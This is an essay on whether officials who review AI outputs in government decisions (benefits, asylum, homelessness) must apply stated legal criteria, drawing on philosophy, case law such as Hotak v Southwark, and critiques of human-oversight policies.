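# Human agency in AI-assisted government decisions: must reviewers apply stated criteria?

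## How AI outputs enter government decisions

Public bodies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant asylum, allow an appeal or open a parcel at the border. In some of these cases, an AI system now scores or classifies the case, recommends an action, summarises the file or drafts a ruling before an official decides. This arrangement is usually called decision support. The output is whatever the system produces for the official, and the reviewer is the official who receives it and makes or approves the decision. There is no agreement about what the reviewer has to do for the result to remain a human decision.

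Official registers give a rough idea of the scale of AI use in government. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 of these as "high-impact", meaning roughly that the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818, about half the list. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Estimates of annual growth differ. Government Executive reports a rise of 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, based on figures that imply a larger total for 2024. Brookings attributes some of the longer-run increase to clearer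 reporting instructions.

Canada published its first government-wide register of AI systems in November 2025. It covers over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to full deployment, but excludes AI in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 39% were in production and 44% were still in development. About 86% of the systems serve government employees rather than the public, so the output usually goes to an official. The paper also notes that Chinook, a tool with a documented role in processing visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name.

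In the Netherlands, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, including 41 for high-risk AI systems and 653 for "impactful" algorithms. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the three countries, partly because the Dutch register includes ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Registers also count systems rather than cases, and one scoring tool at a customs depot may affect more people than a hundred office chatbots.

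### The four links in a decision

An official decision on a case has four links: evidence, finding, criterion and decision. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of US unemployment insurance. When someone files a claim, an adjudicator at the state agency applies two main tests. The claimant must have earned enough to qualify, and must have left the job through no fault of their own.

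Those two tests are stated criteria, meaning tests that a statute, regulation, published policy or (in public purchasing) tender document fixes in advance. The evidence is the material in the file, such as wage records, the employer's letter and the claimant's account. A finding is a conclusion, drawn from that evidence, that the claimant does or does not meet a criterion. The decision is to pay or refuse.

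Suppose a claimant resigned to look after a sick parent, and the file holds a doctor's letter and a resignation email. The adjudicator reads them, concludes that the parent's illness forced the resignation, and so finds that the claimant left through no fault of their own. If the claimant's earnings are sufficient, the adjudicator pays the claim. Mapping means setting out this reasoning for an AI output by stating which criterion the output bears on, which evidence supports it, and whether the case therefore meets the criterion. An adjudicator can err at any step, for example by overlooking the doctor's letter, drawing the wrong conclusion from it, applying a repealed rule, or getting all of that right and then entering the wrong result.

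Criteria differ in how much they leave to judgment. A criterion is determinate if everyone who accepts the same facts would reach the same answer, as with an income limit or a thirty-day application deadline. It is evaluative if people can agree on every fact and still reasonably disagree about the answer, as they can about whether a person is "vulnerable". The earnings test for unemployment benefit is close to determinate. The "no fault" test is evaluative in borderline cases. If a claimant quit to care for a parent, for example, someone has to judge how ill the parent must be and whether another relative could have helped. Determinate criteria can still be hard to apply because the evidence can be poor, as when wage records are missing or forged.

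Software can turn a criterion that calls for judgment into something closer to a fixed rule. Das and colleagues describe Canadian risk-scoring and triage tools that turn judgments officers once made tacitly, case by case, into rules, features and thresholds. Whoever sets a threshold makes an evaluative choice, usually long before the case arrives.

Discretion is the room that law leaves an official to choose between permissible decisions or to weigh considerations. For instance, an adjudicator who finds that a claimant was overpaid may have the power to waive repayment, in which case both waiving and collecting are lawful. This kind of choice differs from applying an evaluative criterion, which requires the official to judge whether the case meets a test, because it can remain after the official has resolved every test. In practice the two overlap.

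### Where each kind of output enters

The table places the common kinds of output in the unemployment example. The entries in the middle column are illustrations.

| Output | In an unemployment claim | Link at which it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | "82 out of 100" for likely fraud | Evidence, by steering which claims officials investigate |
| Classification | "Voluntary resignation" | Finding |
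| Recommendation | "Refuse" | Decision |
| Summary | One page in place of a long interview transcript | Evidence |
| Draft reasons | A full ruling, ready to sign | All four |

Scores mostly enter government decisions at an early stage. Canada's border agency uses probabilistic models to score the risk of low-value courier parcels. Das and colleagues describe this as one of several tools on the Canadian register that determine what deserves attention rather than what the outcome will be. A high score prompts someone to look for evidence, but it is not a finding, because a parcel's resemblance to past suspicious parcels does not establish what is in it. A low score may mean that no official ever looks at the parcel, so there is no reviewer.

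Classifications are closer to findings. The Canadian department that runs employment insurance has a model for "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change", which is effectively a conclusion about each case. Other classifications trigger action in the field. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes camera towers on the US border that classify an object in view as a likely person and alert border agents. The Department of Homeland Security says the system only alerts. Froude, in an opinion piece, replies that the alerts determine where the department sends armed officers.

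A reviewer sees a recommendation but not the steps that led to it, unless the system displays them. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a product called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. In a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office explains that the product's rules include or exclude certain conditions to recommend which immigration action an official should consider next. Training materials obtained by the campaign group Privacy International mention recommendations on immigration bail conditions and deportations. To test such a recommendation, an official has to work back from it to the criterion that would justify the action and the evidence that would meet that criterion.

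Summaries enter when an official is considering the material for a decision. The Home Office has a tool that uses a large language model to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A companion tool finds and summarises country policy information, so it bears partly on the criterion the official applies. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision. The minister responsible told Parliament that the interview tool went into operation on 27 April 2026 and that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, *Asylum*, written answer, 2026). According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools produce new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only point to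 existing sources. This applies to summaries generally.

When an AI system drafts the reasons for a decision, it can affect every step of the reasoning. In Nevada, a Google system compares the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then drafts a recommended decision. An appeals referee then verifies the findings and the law, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent reported that when the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to an incorrect Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The agency said it had fixed both faults. The first fault concerns the legal criterion and the second concerns the evidence, but both would appear in the same complete draft ruling, and a referee who checked only whether the result looked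 sensible could miss either.

AI can also help write the criteria. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, cites reporting that senior officials at the US Department of Transportation plan to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules. Drafting rules is lawmaking rather than deciding a case, but a reviewer may later judge another system's output against a rule drafted this way.

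### Support, automation and the rubber stamp

Martin and colleagues rank nine uses of AI in benefits work by their probable influence on the outcome. Gathering documents into one file and turning scanned pages into text rank lowest. Summaries and translations come soon after, followed by error checks, scheduling and chatbots. Flagging claims as suspected fraud and issuing a preliminary decision for an adjudicator to review rank near the top. Full automation ranks highest and is the only use that removes the adjudicator by design. They put a Michigan unemployment system in this class. It falsely accused thousands of claimants of fraud, some of whom reported facing fines as high as $100,000.

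A solely automated decision is one taken with no meaningful human involvement, so a decision can be solely automated even if an official takes part in it. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, guidance for London councils on UK data protection law, treats human review as one factor in whether a decision is solely automated, and warns against token review.

Rubber-stamping is approving an output without judging for oneself whether the case meets the criteria. The resulting decision may well be correct. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong. The two often occur together, but automation bias is only one possible cause of rubber-stamping. A reviewer with four minutes per file may sign without reading, even if they don't particularly trust the system. Automation bias can also occur without rubber-stamping, as when a reviewer studies the file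 and forms a judgment but misses the document that contradicts the output.

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's output. Office procedure can make overriding an output more work than accepting it. Privacy International found that officials using the Home Office system for immigration cases had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of judgment, because a reviewer who examines every file and always agrees has the same count as one who accepts every output without examining anything.

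### Whose agency

"Human agency" can refer to three different people or groups in this setting, and writers do not always say which they mean.

The reviewer has agency when the decision comes from their own judgment, so that a different view of the case would have led to a different result. The public has agency through its laws. Voters elect a legislature that sets the tests for a benefit, and the public's choice takes effect when officials decide by those tests. The affected person has agency when they can learn the reasons for a decision and answer them, for example by producing a missing payslip or arguing that the official misread the rule.

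Officials, the public and claimants can each have agency in a decision without the others having it. An adjudicator who pays every sympathetic claimant, whatever the statute provides, exercises a good deal of personal judgment but overrides the public's rule. A program that applies the earnings test without error carries out that rule with no reviewer. In either case, a claimant could receive a refusal letter that gives no reasons to contest. LOTI's principle that there must always be a human who can control the process, explain why things happened and respond directly to residents covers the agency of officials and residents, but not that of the legislature.

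The affected person's position depends heavily on what the file contains. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* argues that a case summary or drafted rationale shapes what the next reader sees as relevant and what anyone can later challenge. In the asylum cases, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objects to the summarising tools. According to EIN, the group expects the legal opinion to lead to challenges by applicants who believe AI was used in their assessment. Applicants who never learn that a tool summarised their interview will find it hard to bring such a challenge.

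### The question and three answers

Views differ on whether a reviewer who receives an AI output must apply the stated criteria to the case for the decision to count as a human one. On one view, the decision stays human only if the reviewer tests the output against the criteria set in law or published policy. On a second view, humans exercise agency by choosing the system and auditing its results, rather than by reviewing each case. On a third, good judgment goes beyond any stated criteria, so a reviewer who has only applied them has not yet exercised it.

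## The argument that a reviewer must apply stated criteria

One view is that a decision stays human only if the reviewer tests the AI's output against stated criteria. This view depends on a four-step argument. The first step comes from the philosophy of action and the second from public law.

1. To decide a case is to act for reasons.
2. An official's legitimate reasons are the ones the law supplies.
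3. An AI output is not a reason of that kind until someone ties it to a criterion.
4. So a reviewer who signs an output without making that tie has not decided the case.

If the argument is sound, a reviewer who signs a correct output without mapping it to the stated criteria has not decided the case, much as a clerk who posts a judge's ruling has not ruled. This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that careless reviewers make mistakes. However, the third step refers to "someone" and the fourth to "a reviewer". The people who designed the tool might have mapped its outputs to the criteria in advance, and the argument needs a reason why that would not be enough.

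### Acting for a reason

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. A man who is asked why he is pumping water may reply that he is filling the house's tank, which gives his reason. If he replies that he didn't know he was pumping, the question does not apply and he was not pumping intentionally. By this standard, a reviewer who has decided to refuse a claim should be able to say why.

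Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a good reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For Davidson, the reason must also cause the action. Suppose a reviewer sees a payslip showing that a benefits claimant earned too little to qualify, and she refuses the claim. If she refused because the screen showed "refuse" and her shift was ending, the payslip justifies the refusal but doesn't explain it. Her written reasons might still cite the payslip.

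John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of guidance control, the kind of control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, summarise its two conditions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes responsiveness as a combination of receptivity, the capacity to recognise a relevant reason, and reactivity, the capacity to act on it. A reviewer with no time to open a doctor's letter is not receptive to what is in it. A reviewer who reads the letter, sees that the claimant should win, and signs the refusal anyway because her manager dislikes overrides is receptive but fails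 to react.

These accounts support the first premise, but they don't show that a rubber-stamping reviewer acts without reasons. If asked why she refused the claim, she might say that the tool is usually right, or that she had forty files to clear. Both are good answers to Anscombe's question. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on a random process and must accept being held accountable for the result.

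So a reviewer who rubber-stamps does decide to go along with the tool. The argument establishes only that she has not decided whether the claimant meets the criterion. The stronger conclusion, that she has not decided the case, also requires the premise about which reasons count.

### The reasons the law supplies

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog, uses homelessness as an example. According to *Vulnerable people*, guidance from the housing charity Shelter, an English council has a long-term duty to house a homeless applicant only if it is satisfied that the applicant has a "priority need". Pregnant women and people with children qualify automatically. Others qualify if they are vulnerable because of a factor listed in the legislation, such as old age or disability.

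Shelter's *Advising on vulnerability and priority need* explains that the courts developed the test for "vulnerable", which the legislation does not define. In *Hotak v Southwark* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the applicant must be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person would be if made homeless. Under the fuller version in *Clarke v RB Greenwich* (2026), the council should ask whether the applicant would suffer, or risk suffering, harm that an ordinary person would not, and whether that harm would make a noticeable difference to the applicant's ability to deal with homelessness. The stated criterion is therefore an evaluative word in a statute, as the courts have interpreted it.

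In the same judgment, the Supreme Court rejected several considerations that councils and lower courts had relied on. A council may not take its own shortage of money or housing into account when it assesses vulnerability, although an earlier Court of Appeal judgment had said that it could. Officers should be wary of asking whether applicants can "fend for themselves", a phrase that is not in the statute, because some people who can fend for themselves may still be vulnerable. The court also said it was "plainly wrong" to suggest, as two of Southwark's review letters had, that the council did not have to house a household that included a healthy adult.

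An officer who refused an applicant because the council had no flats left would have had an understandable reason, but not one the law allowed. The second premise requires this distinction, which is well supported for a finding on vulnerability.

The argument applies mainly to findings and is less secure for choices that remain open to an official once the findings are made. After finding that Sifatullah Hotak had no priority need, Southwark's reviewer also declined to use a separate discretionary power to house him. The law limits the reasons an official may have for using such a power or declining to use it, but doesn't dictate them, so there may be no stated criterion to apply.

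### A forecast of past decisions

Huq's example involves a hypothetical tool, trained on past homelessness decisions, that forecasts what officers would have decided about a new applicant from the applicant's details. The officer must instead decide whether this applicant would be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person if made homeless. The two answers will often agree, since the earlier officers were trying to apply the law, but they can differ in at least two ways.

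One problem is that the law changes. For years before *Hotak*, councils followed a 1998 judgment that compared applicants with "an ordinary homeless person". Some judges took this to mean the homeless people the council in question dealt with, so a seriously ill applicant could fail because many local homeless people were also seriously ill. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Hotak*. A tool trained on decisions from those years would have learned partly from the wrong comparison, and the better it forecast those decisions, the more closely it would reproduce the mistake.

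The other is that officers make mistakes even when the law stays the same. In *Hotak* the Supreme Court accepted that help from a relative can be relevant, but only if the relative would provide it consistently and predictably. Even then, the officer must ask whether the applicant would still be vulnerable with that help. If past officers often skipped that question, a tool could learn that having an adult relative in the household usually means a refusal, and it would predict their decisions well because it had learned their mistake.

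Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the missing property "tracking". They developed the idea for autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more widely. A system tracks when its behaviour responds to both the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Their example of failure is an image classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. In the housing example, the relevant reason is the legal test and the relevant fact is how the applicant would cope. The tool responds to whatever predicted earlier decisions, which may include features that are irrelevant to the legal test.

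The Supreme Court also warned that using statistics to determine vulnerability is "a very dangerous exercise". It quoted an earlier judge's discussion of an applicant who was at risk of suicide. The judge reasoned that even if suicide is more common among homeless people, this may show only that people with that kind of history are more likely to lose their homes. It would not make any of them less vulnerable. A trained model is more specific than the population figures the court had in mind, because it uses details of the individual, but a score from Huq's tool still describes how officers decided similar files.

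Adding an explanation to the score does not solve the problem. Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that common explanation methods identify which features influenced a prediction but do not show whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. An officer might learn that "lives with adult relative" lowered an applicant's score, but not whether the relative will still be there when the applicant has nowhere to live. The explanation could prompt her to find out. If she then reads the relative's statement and works out what it means for the legal test, she has tied the output to a criterion.

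The third premise is persuasive for this tool. It would be weaker for a tool designed to apply the legal test directly and checked against cases with reliable answers. The designers would already have partly tied that tool's output to the legal test, although an officer would still need to know that they had done so and that the tool was designed for cases like the applicant's.

### One applicant, two file notes

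The two notes below are invented. Both concern an applicant, Mr A, who has epilepsy and lives with his sister in a flat they are about to lose. The 81% is the tool's estimate of the probability that a past officer would have refused him.

> *Illustration: a rubber-stamped note*
>
> Mr A, 46, epilepsy. Lives with sister. Tool result: not in priority need (81%). I have considered the file and agree with the assessment. Mr A does not fall within any of the priority need categories. Refuse.

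> *Illustration: a mapped note*
>
> Criterion: Would Mr A, because of his epilepsy and memory problems, be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person if made homeless?
>
> Evidence: The neurologist's letter records two hospital admissions in the past year. Both followed missed tablets, on days when Mr A's sister was away. His sister states that she gives him his tablets twice a day. From 1 June she will live at her new employer's house, where he cannot stay.
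>
> Finding: Without his sister, Mr A would probably miss doses and have seizures. This risk, which an ordinary person would not face, would make homelessness noticeably harder for Mr A to deal with. I find that he would be vulnerable.
>
> Tool result: Not in priority need (81%), a forecast from past decisions. The tool uses the application form, which lists the sister as a household member, but not her statement. I do not follow the result.
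>
> Decision: Priority need.

The rubber-stamped note does not connect Mr A's circumstances to the test, so he would have nothing specific to challenge, although the statement "I have considered the file" may be true. According to Shelter's *Priority need refusal letters*, a refusal letter is not usually lawful if it only lists the categories and records that the applicant falls into none of them. A council does not have to define "vulnerable" or describe the ordinary person it has in mind, so the mapped note is more explicit about the test than a letter has to be.

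Mapping doesn't always lead to an override. If Mr A's sister were going to stay with him wherever he went and keep giving him his tablets, the same officer might well find that he was not vulnerable, and so agree with the tool. The Supreme Court similarly said in *Hotak* that an applicant whose condition responds to regular medication, and who could collect and take it without help while homeless, would not realistically be vulnerable.

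### What separates review from rubber-stamping

Both officers in the example had to approve the result before it took effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on how people take part in running AI systems, argues that a person who must click "approve" on every decision but exercises no genuine judgment is part of the decision process but does not oversee it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone actively questions the evidence and reasoning. The premises lead to five conditions that make this distinction more exact.

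The reviewer has to know the legal criterion before she can tell whether the output is relevant to it. Suppose Mr A's officer wrongly believed that the test was whether he could fend for himself. Even if she read the whole file, thought hard and reached an honest conclusion, she would have answered the wrong question. This condition follows from the premise that the law supplies an official's reasons.

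*Access to the evidence.* The facts of the case connect an output to a criterion. An officer who sees only "lives with sister" cannot discover that the sister is leaving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a person whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on. That person is present and can affect what happens, but doesn't have enough information to control it. Access also requires time. An officer who has four minutes for a two-hundred-page file can read perhaps the first ten pages.

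*A finding of one's own.* Davidson's point about causes explains why the officer's own conclusion about Mr A has to be what leads her to sign. She can rely on experts to reach it. Shelter describes a case in which the Court of Appeal criticised a council for preferring the opinion of its own medical adviser, a GP, to that of the applicant's psychiatrists, but the housing authority still makes the final decision on vulnerability. The neurologist can tell the officer how likely Mr A is to have a seizure, and the officer then has to judge whether that makes him significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person.

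A reviewer who makes their own finding can still make a poor one. The Supreme Court heard Patrick Kanu's appeal together with Hotak's. Southwark's medical service had advised the council to treat Kanu as having a priority need, because he was at risk of harming himself and other people. The council did not adopt this advice and decided that he had no priority need, but the Supreme Court later found errors in the reasoning of its review letter.

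*Power to depart.* *LAAF* describes override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. A reviewer needs this power because deciding a case means that one's finding settles the outcome. The requirement does not follow from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which concerns the process that actually produced an action and does not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. Suppose the software locks Mr A's result, and his officer studies the file and happens to agree with it. Her conclusion may be fully responsive to the evidence, but it has no effect on what happens to him. A formal right may also make little difference if using it takes extra work, as in the Home Office's immigration system, where officials had to give an explanation only when they rejected the output.

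Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge for the idea of an answer that would have changed had the evidence been different. In one of their examples, a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final instead. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, convinced that Federer has won. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, and the fan had good grounds for it. But the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A reviewer is in the same position if they sign a correct refusal but would have signed it whatever the neurologist had written.

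This last condition matters because the other four can all hold while the tool still determines the result. An officer with automation bias may know the test, read the file, write out a conclusion and have every right to override the tool, but still be so influenced by the 81% that she would have found a way to agree with it. A careful reviewer who never overrides a very good tool also meets the condition, provided she would have done so if the evidence had called for it.

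The condition needs some tolerance, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice someone has to set a threshold for how reliably a system should respond to the relevant facts, and reviewers need a similar threshold. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons, once weighed, may not favour a single option. In a borderline case, two careful officers could read the same file and reach opposite findings on vulnerability, and a slightly stronger medical letter might not change either finding. The fair test is whether the officer's finding would have changed if the evidence had clearly supported the opposite one.

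### Responsible without having decided

A reviewer who fails these conditions may still be responsible for what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second requirement for human control, "tracing", is that one can always trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. They compare this to a drunk driver who cannot control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, an officer who could have read Mr A's file and chose not to is responsible for the refusal. If her manager allowed four minutes per file, much of the responsibility traces back to the manager.

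They also describe a duty that arises before any particular case. A pilot should check in advance that the aircraft's systems will allow what the situation may require. A reviewer in a new job could likewise ask, before the first file arrives, whether the software displays the evidence and whether she can change a result.

A person can therefore be responsible for a refusal without having decided the case. A public body can nearly always name somebody who is responsible for a rubber-stamped refusal, but naming that person does not supply the missing finding. Kozlovski discusses a hiring example from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects April's application because a system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. April can demand an explanation from Herbert, since he had the final say. He can tell her what the system recommended, but if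 that was his only reason, he can't point to anything about April that justified rejecting her.

### Deferring to a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave what is probably the best-known account of when it makes sense to let someone else's judgment replace one's own. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Two people in a dispute may hand it to an arbitrator on this basis, and the arbitrator's ruling then replaces their own weighing. If they treated the ruling as just one more consideration, they would bring back the errors and biases they had hoped to avoid.

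If a tool is better than officers at judging vulnerability, the same reasoning seems to apply. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers are right in 80 cases out of 100, the tool is right in 90, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases, and the tool will be right in 18 of those. An officer who always follows the tool will get 90 cases right. An officer who settles the disagreements herself must pick the right side in at least 19 of the 26 to do better. If she knew these figures and doubted she could do that, wanting to apply the law correctly would give her a good reason to defer.

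The objection does not show that Huq's tool passes Raz's test. That test concerns the reasons that already apply to the officer, which here means the legal test for vulnerability. If a developer reports 90% accuracy measured against past decisions, the figure shows only how often the tool agrees with earlier officers, so it can't show that the tool is better than they were.

A different tool might pass, but proving it would be hard because it would require a set of cases with reliable answers. For a determinate criterion such as an earnings limit, corrected wage records could provide them. For vulnerability, the closest substitutes might be the findings of a panel of experienced officers, or a record of the harm that refused applicants later suffered. Neither is complete, since panels can disagree and the council never learns how the people it housed would have fared without a home. The case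 for deference is therefore much harder to establish for evaluative criteria than for determinate ones.

Raz also noticed that people can sometimes spot an authority's mistake without redoing its work. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is wrong. An officer could similarly accept a tool's results unless something is obviously wrong. With the sister's statement open, she would probably catch the error in Mr A's case. This would be a sensible way to use a reliable tool, and much better than signing blindly. But she would make no finding of her own in files where nothing looked wrong.

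So Raz's point defeats one version of the argument, because it shows that deferring to an output can be rational and can count as acting for a good reason. A defender of the four steps needs a different objection to deferring.

### Power held on behalf of the public

The most promising objection is that an official has no right to give away her power to decide. A private investor may follow a friend's advice unquestioningly, because the money is the investor's own. A trustee who let the same friend make every decision would be doing something wrong even if the friend had excellent judgment, because the trust gave the job to the trustee. Officials are more like trustees. The public, through its legislature, set the test for vulnerability and chose who should apply it, which in England is the local housing authority. An article in Local Government Lawyer on AI in homelessness reviews concludes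 that statutory review duties must stay with qualified officers.

Raz's theory allows this reply. In a later essay, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he added that deference is justified only where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. He was thinking mainly of personal life, where most people would rather choose their own friends than have an expert choose better ones. An official has no such personal stake in deciding. Her reason to decide for herself comes from the people who gave her the power and from the applicant, who can put a case to an officer and expect her to consider it.

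This reply shows that greater accuracy does not by itself transfer a public power. If a tool outperformed every housing officer in England, that would be a good argument for changing the law, but the existing law would apply until it was changed.

It is less successful in showing that each reviewer must map each output. The law gives the decision to the council, and councils act through policies, procedures and software as well as individual officers. A council could say that it exercised its judgment when it chose and tested the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is compatible with this, because the reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. On their view, a system may be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons.

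To show that a reviewer must apply the criterion, the argument also needs the premise that the criterion itself calls for individual attention to the applicant. The Supreme Court supplied this premise for vulnerability in *Hotak*. It held that a council must pay close attention to the applicant's particular circumstances and consider them together, and must decide from the evidence in each case whether a relative will really help. It is difficult to see how a council could do this for Mr A if nobody considered what his sister's move would mean for him. A limit on earnings doesn't require comparable attention. If the wage records are accurate, a reviewer who repeats a program's subtraction checks the arithmetic but exercises very little judgment.

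The reply also has a disadvantage for applicants. In the invented figures above, a council that relied on its officers' unaided findings would get ten more cases wrong in every hundred than one that always followed the tool. Some of those errors would leave vulnerable people without a home. Showing officers the tool's result and requiring them to map it could narrow or even reverse the gap, but only if they are good at recognising when the tool is wrong.

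## The view that agency lies in choosing and auditing the system

Mapping protects an applicant only if officers can tell when the tool is wrong. Some legal scholars doubt that they can, or think that other safeguards would do more good. In their view, people govern an AI system by deciding whether to use it and for what, testing it, and withdrawing it if it fails. If a council did all this properly, having an officer then review each file would add little.

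Scholars who are sceptical of automation and scholars who support it hold this view for different reasons. Sceptics think a promise of human review lets governments adopt systems they should have rejected. Supporters think a well-built system can outperform officials, so requiring an official to approve each result may make decisions worse.

### What oversight policies ask for

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents that call for such oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals. He limits "oversight" to a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, for example when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

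He found three approaches. Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all relevant information.

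Green argues that none of the three is a reliable safeguard. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs whatever the system produces. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and he reads the experiments on reviewers as showing that their overrides usually make decisions worse. None of the seven documents that ask for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. He found no policy that required an agency to test, before using a system, whether people could oversee it.

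He attributes part of the difficulty to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency usually buys an automated system because it does some task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its work. This point applies most strongly to predictions. A housing officer may be unable to tell whether 81% is the right figure for Mr A, the invented applicant with epilepsy, but she can still notice that the tool never used his sister's statement.

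The survey is better evidence of which approaches exist than of how common each one is. Green found the documents by searching legislation, academic literature and news reports, and ten of the fourteen that stress discretion concern risk scoring in US criminal justice and child welfare. The survey also came out before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, although it includes the 2021 proposal.

### False security and misplaced blame

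Green also objects that when an agency promises human review, people are less likely to ask whether it should be using the system at all. This objection would apply even if reviewers were good at their job.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green replies that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. If it may, he argues, the court still had to decide whether the tool was accurate and fair enough for that use.

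His dilemma leaves out the possibility that a score prompts a judge to look again at the evidence and change the sentence because of that evidence. But the court would still have needed to know whether the tool directs attention to the right cases.

A reviewer's presence also affects who gets the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the technology.

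He also describes how an agency can promote an algorithm as objective but emphasize human review when criticized. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. After criticism, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) call a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the system, which may stay in use with its faults uncorrected.

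They sort failures of human review into five groups: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. A reviewer may have no control over four of these. An officer can't repair a biased model, extend a four-minute limit or redesign a screen that hides the evidence.

Chiodo and colleagues also use the theory of computation to describe how much a reviewer can affect the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the system or let it finish. In "endpoint action", the system does part of the work and the person completes it with one substantive answer. In "involved interaction", the two go back and forth, and the person's answers affect what the system does next. An officer who has only "approve" and "stop" buttons is a trivial monitor, however senior she is, while one who reads the evidence and makes the finding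 herself performs at least an endpoint action.

They think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. Its drawback is that each exchange makes the process easier to explain but makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. Their analysis therefore supports giving reviewers more influence at least as much as it supports moving oversight elsewhere.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without evidence that the human has any effect. The phrase makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor information to an operator and receives instructions back, but they point out that decision systems normally have no such return path. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person has and whether any research demonstrates it.

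### Justification first, then approval

Green would replace the promise of human review with a two-stage process that an agency must complete before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the system. In it, the agency must consider whether the use is so objectionable that no safeguard could make it acceptable. He considers police facial recognition one such use.

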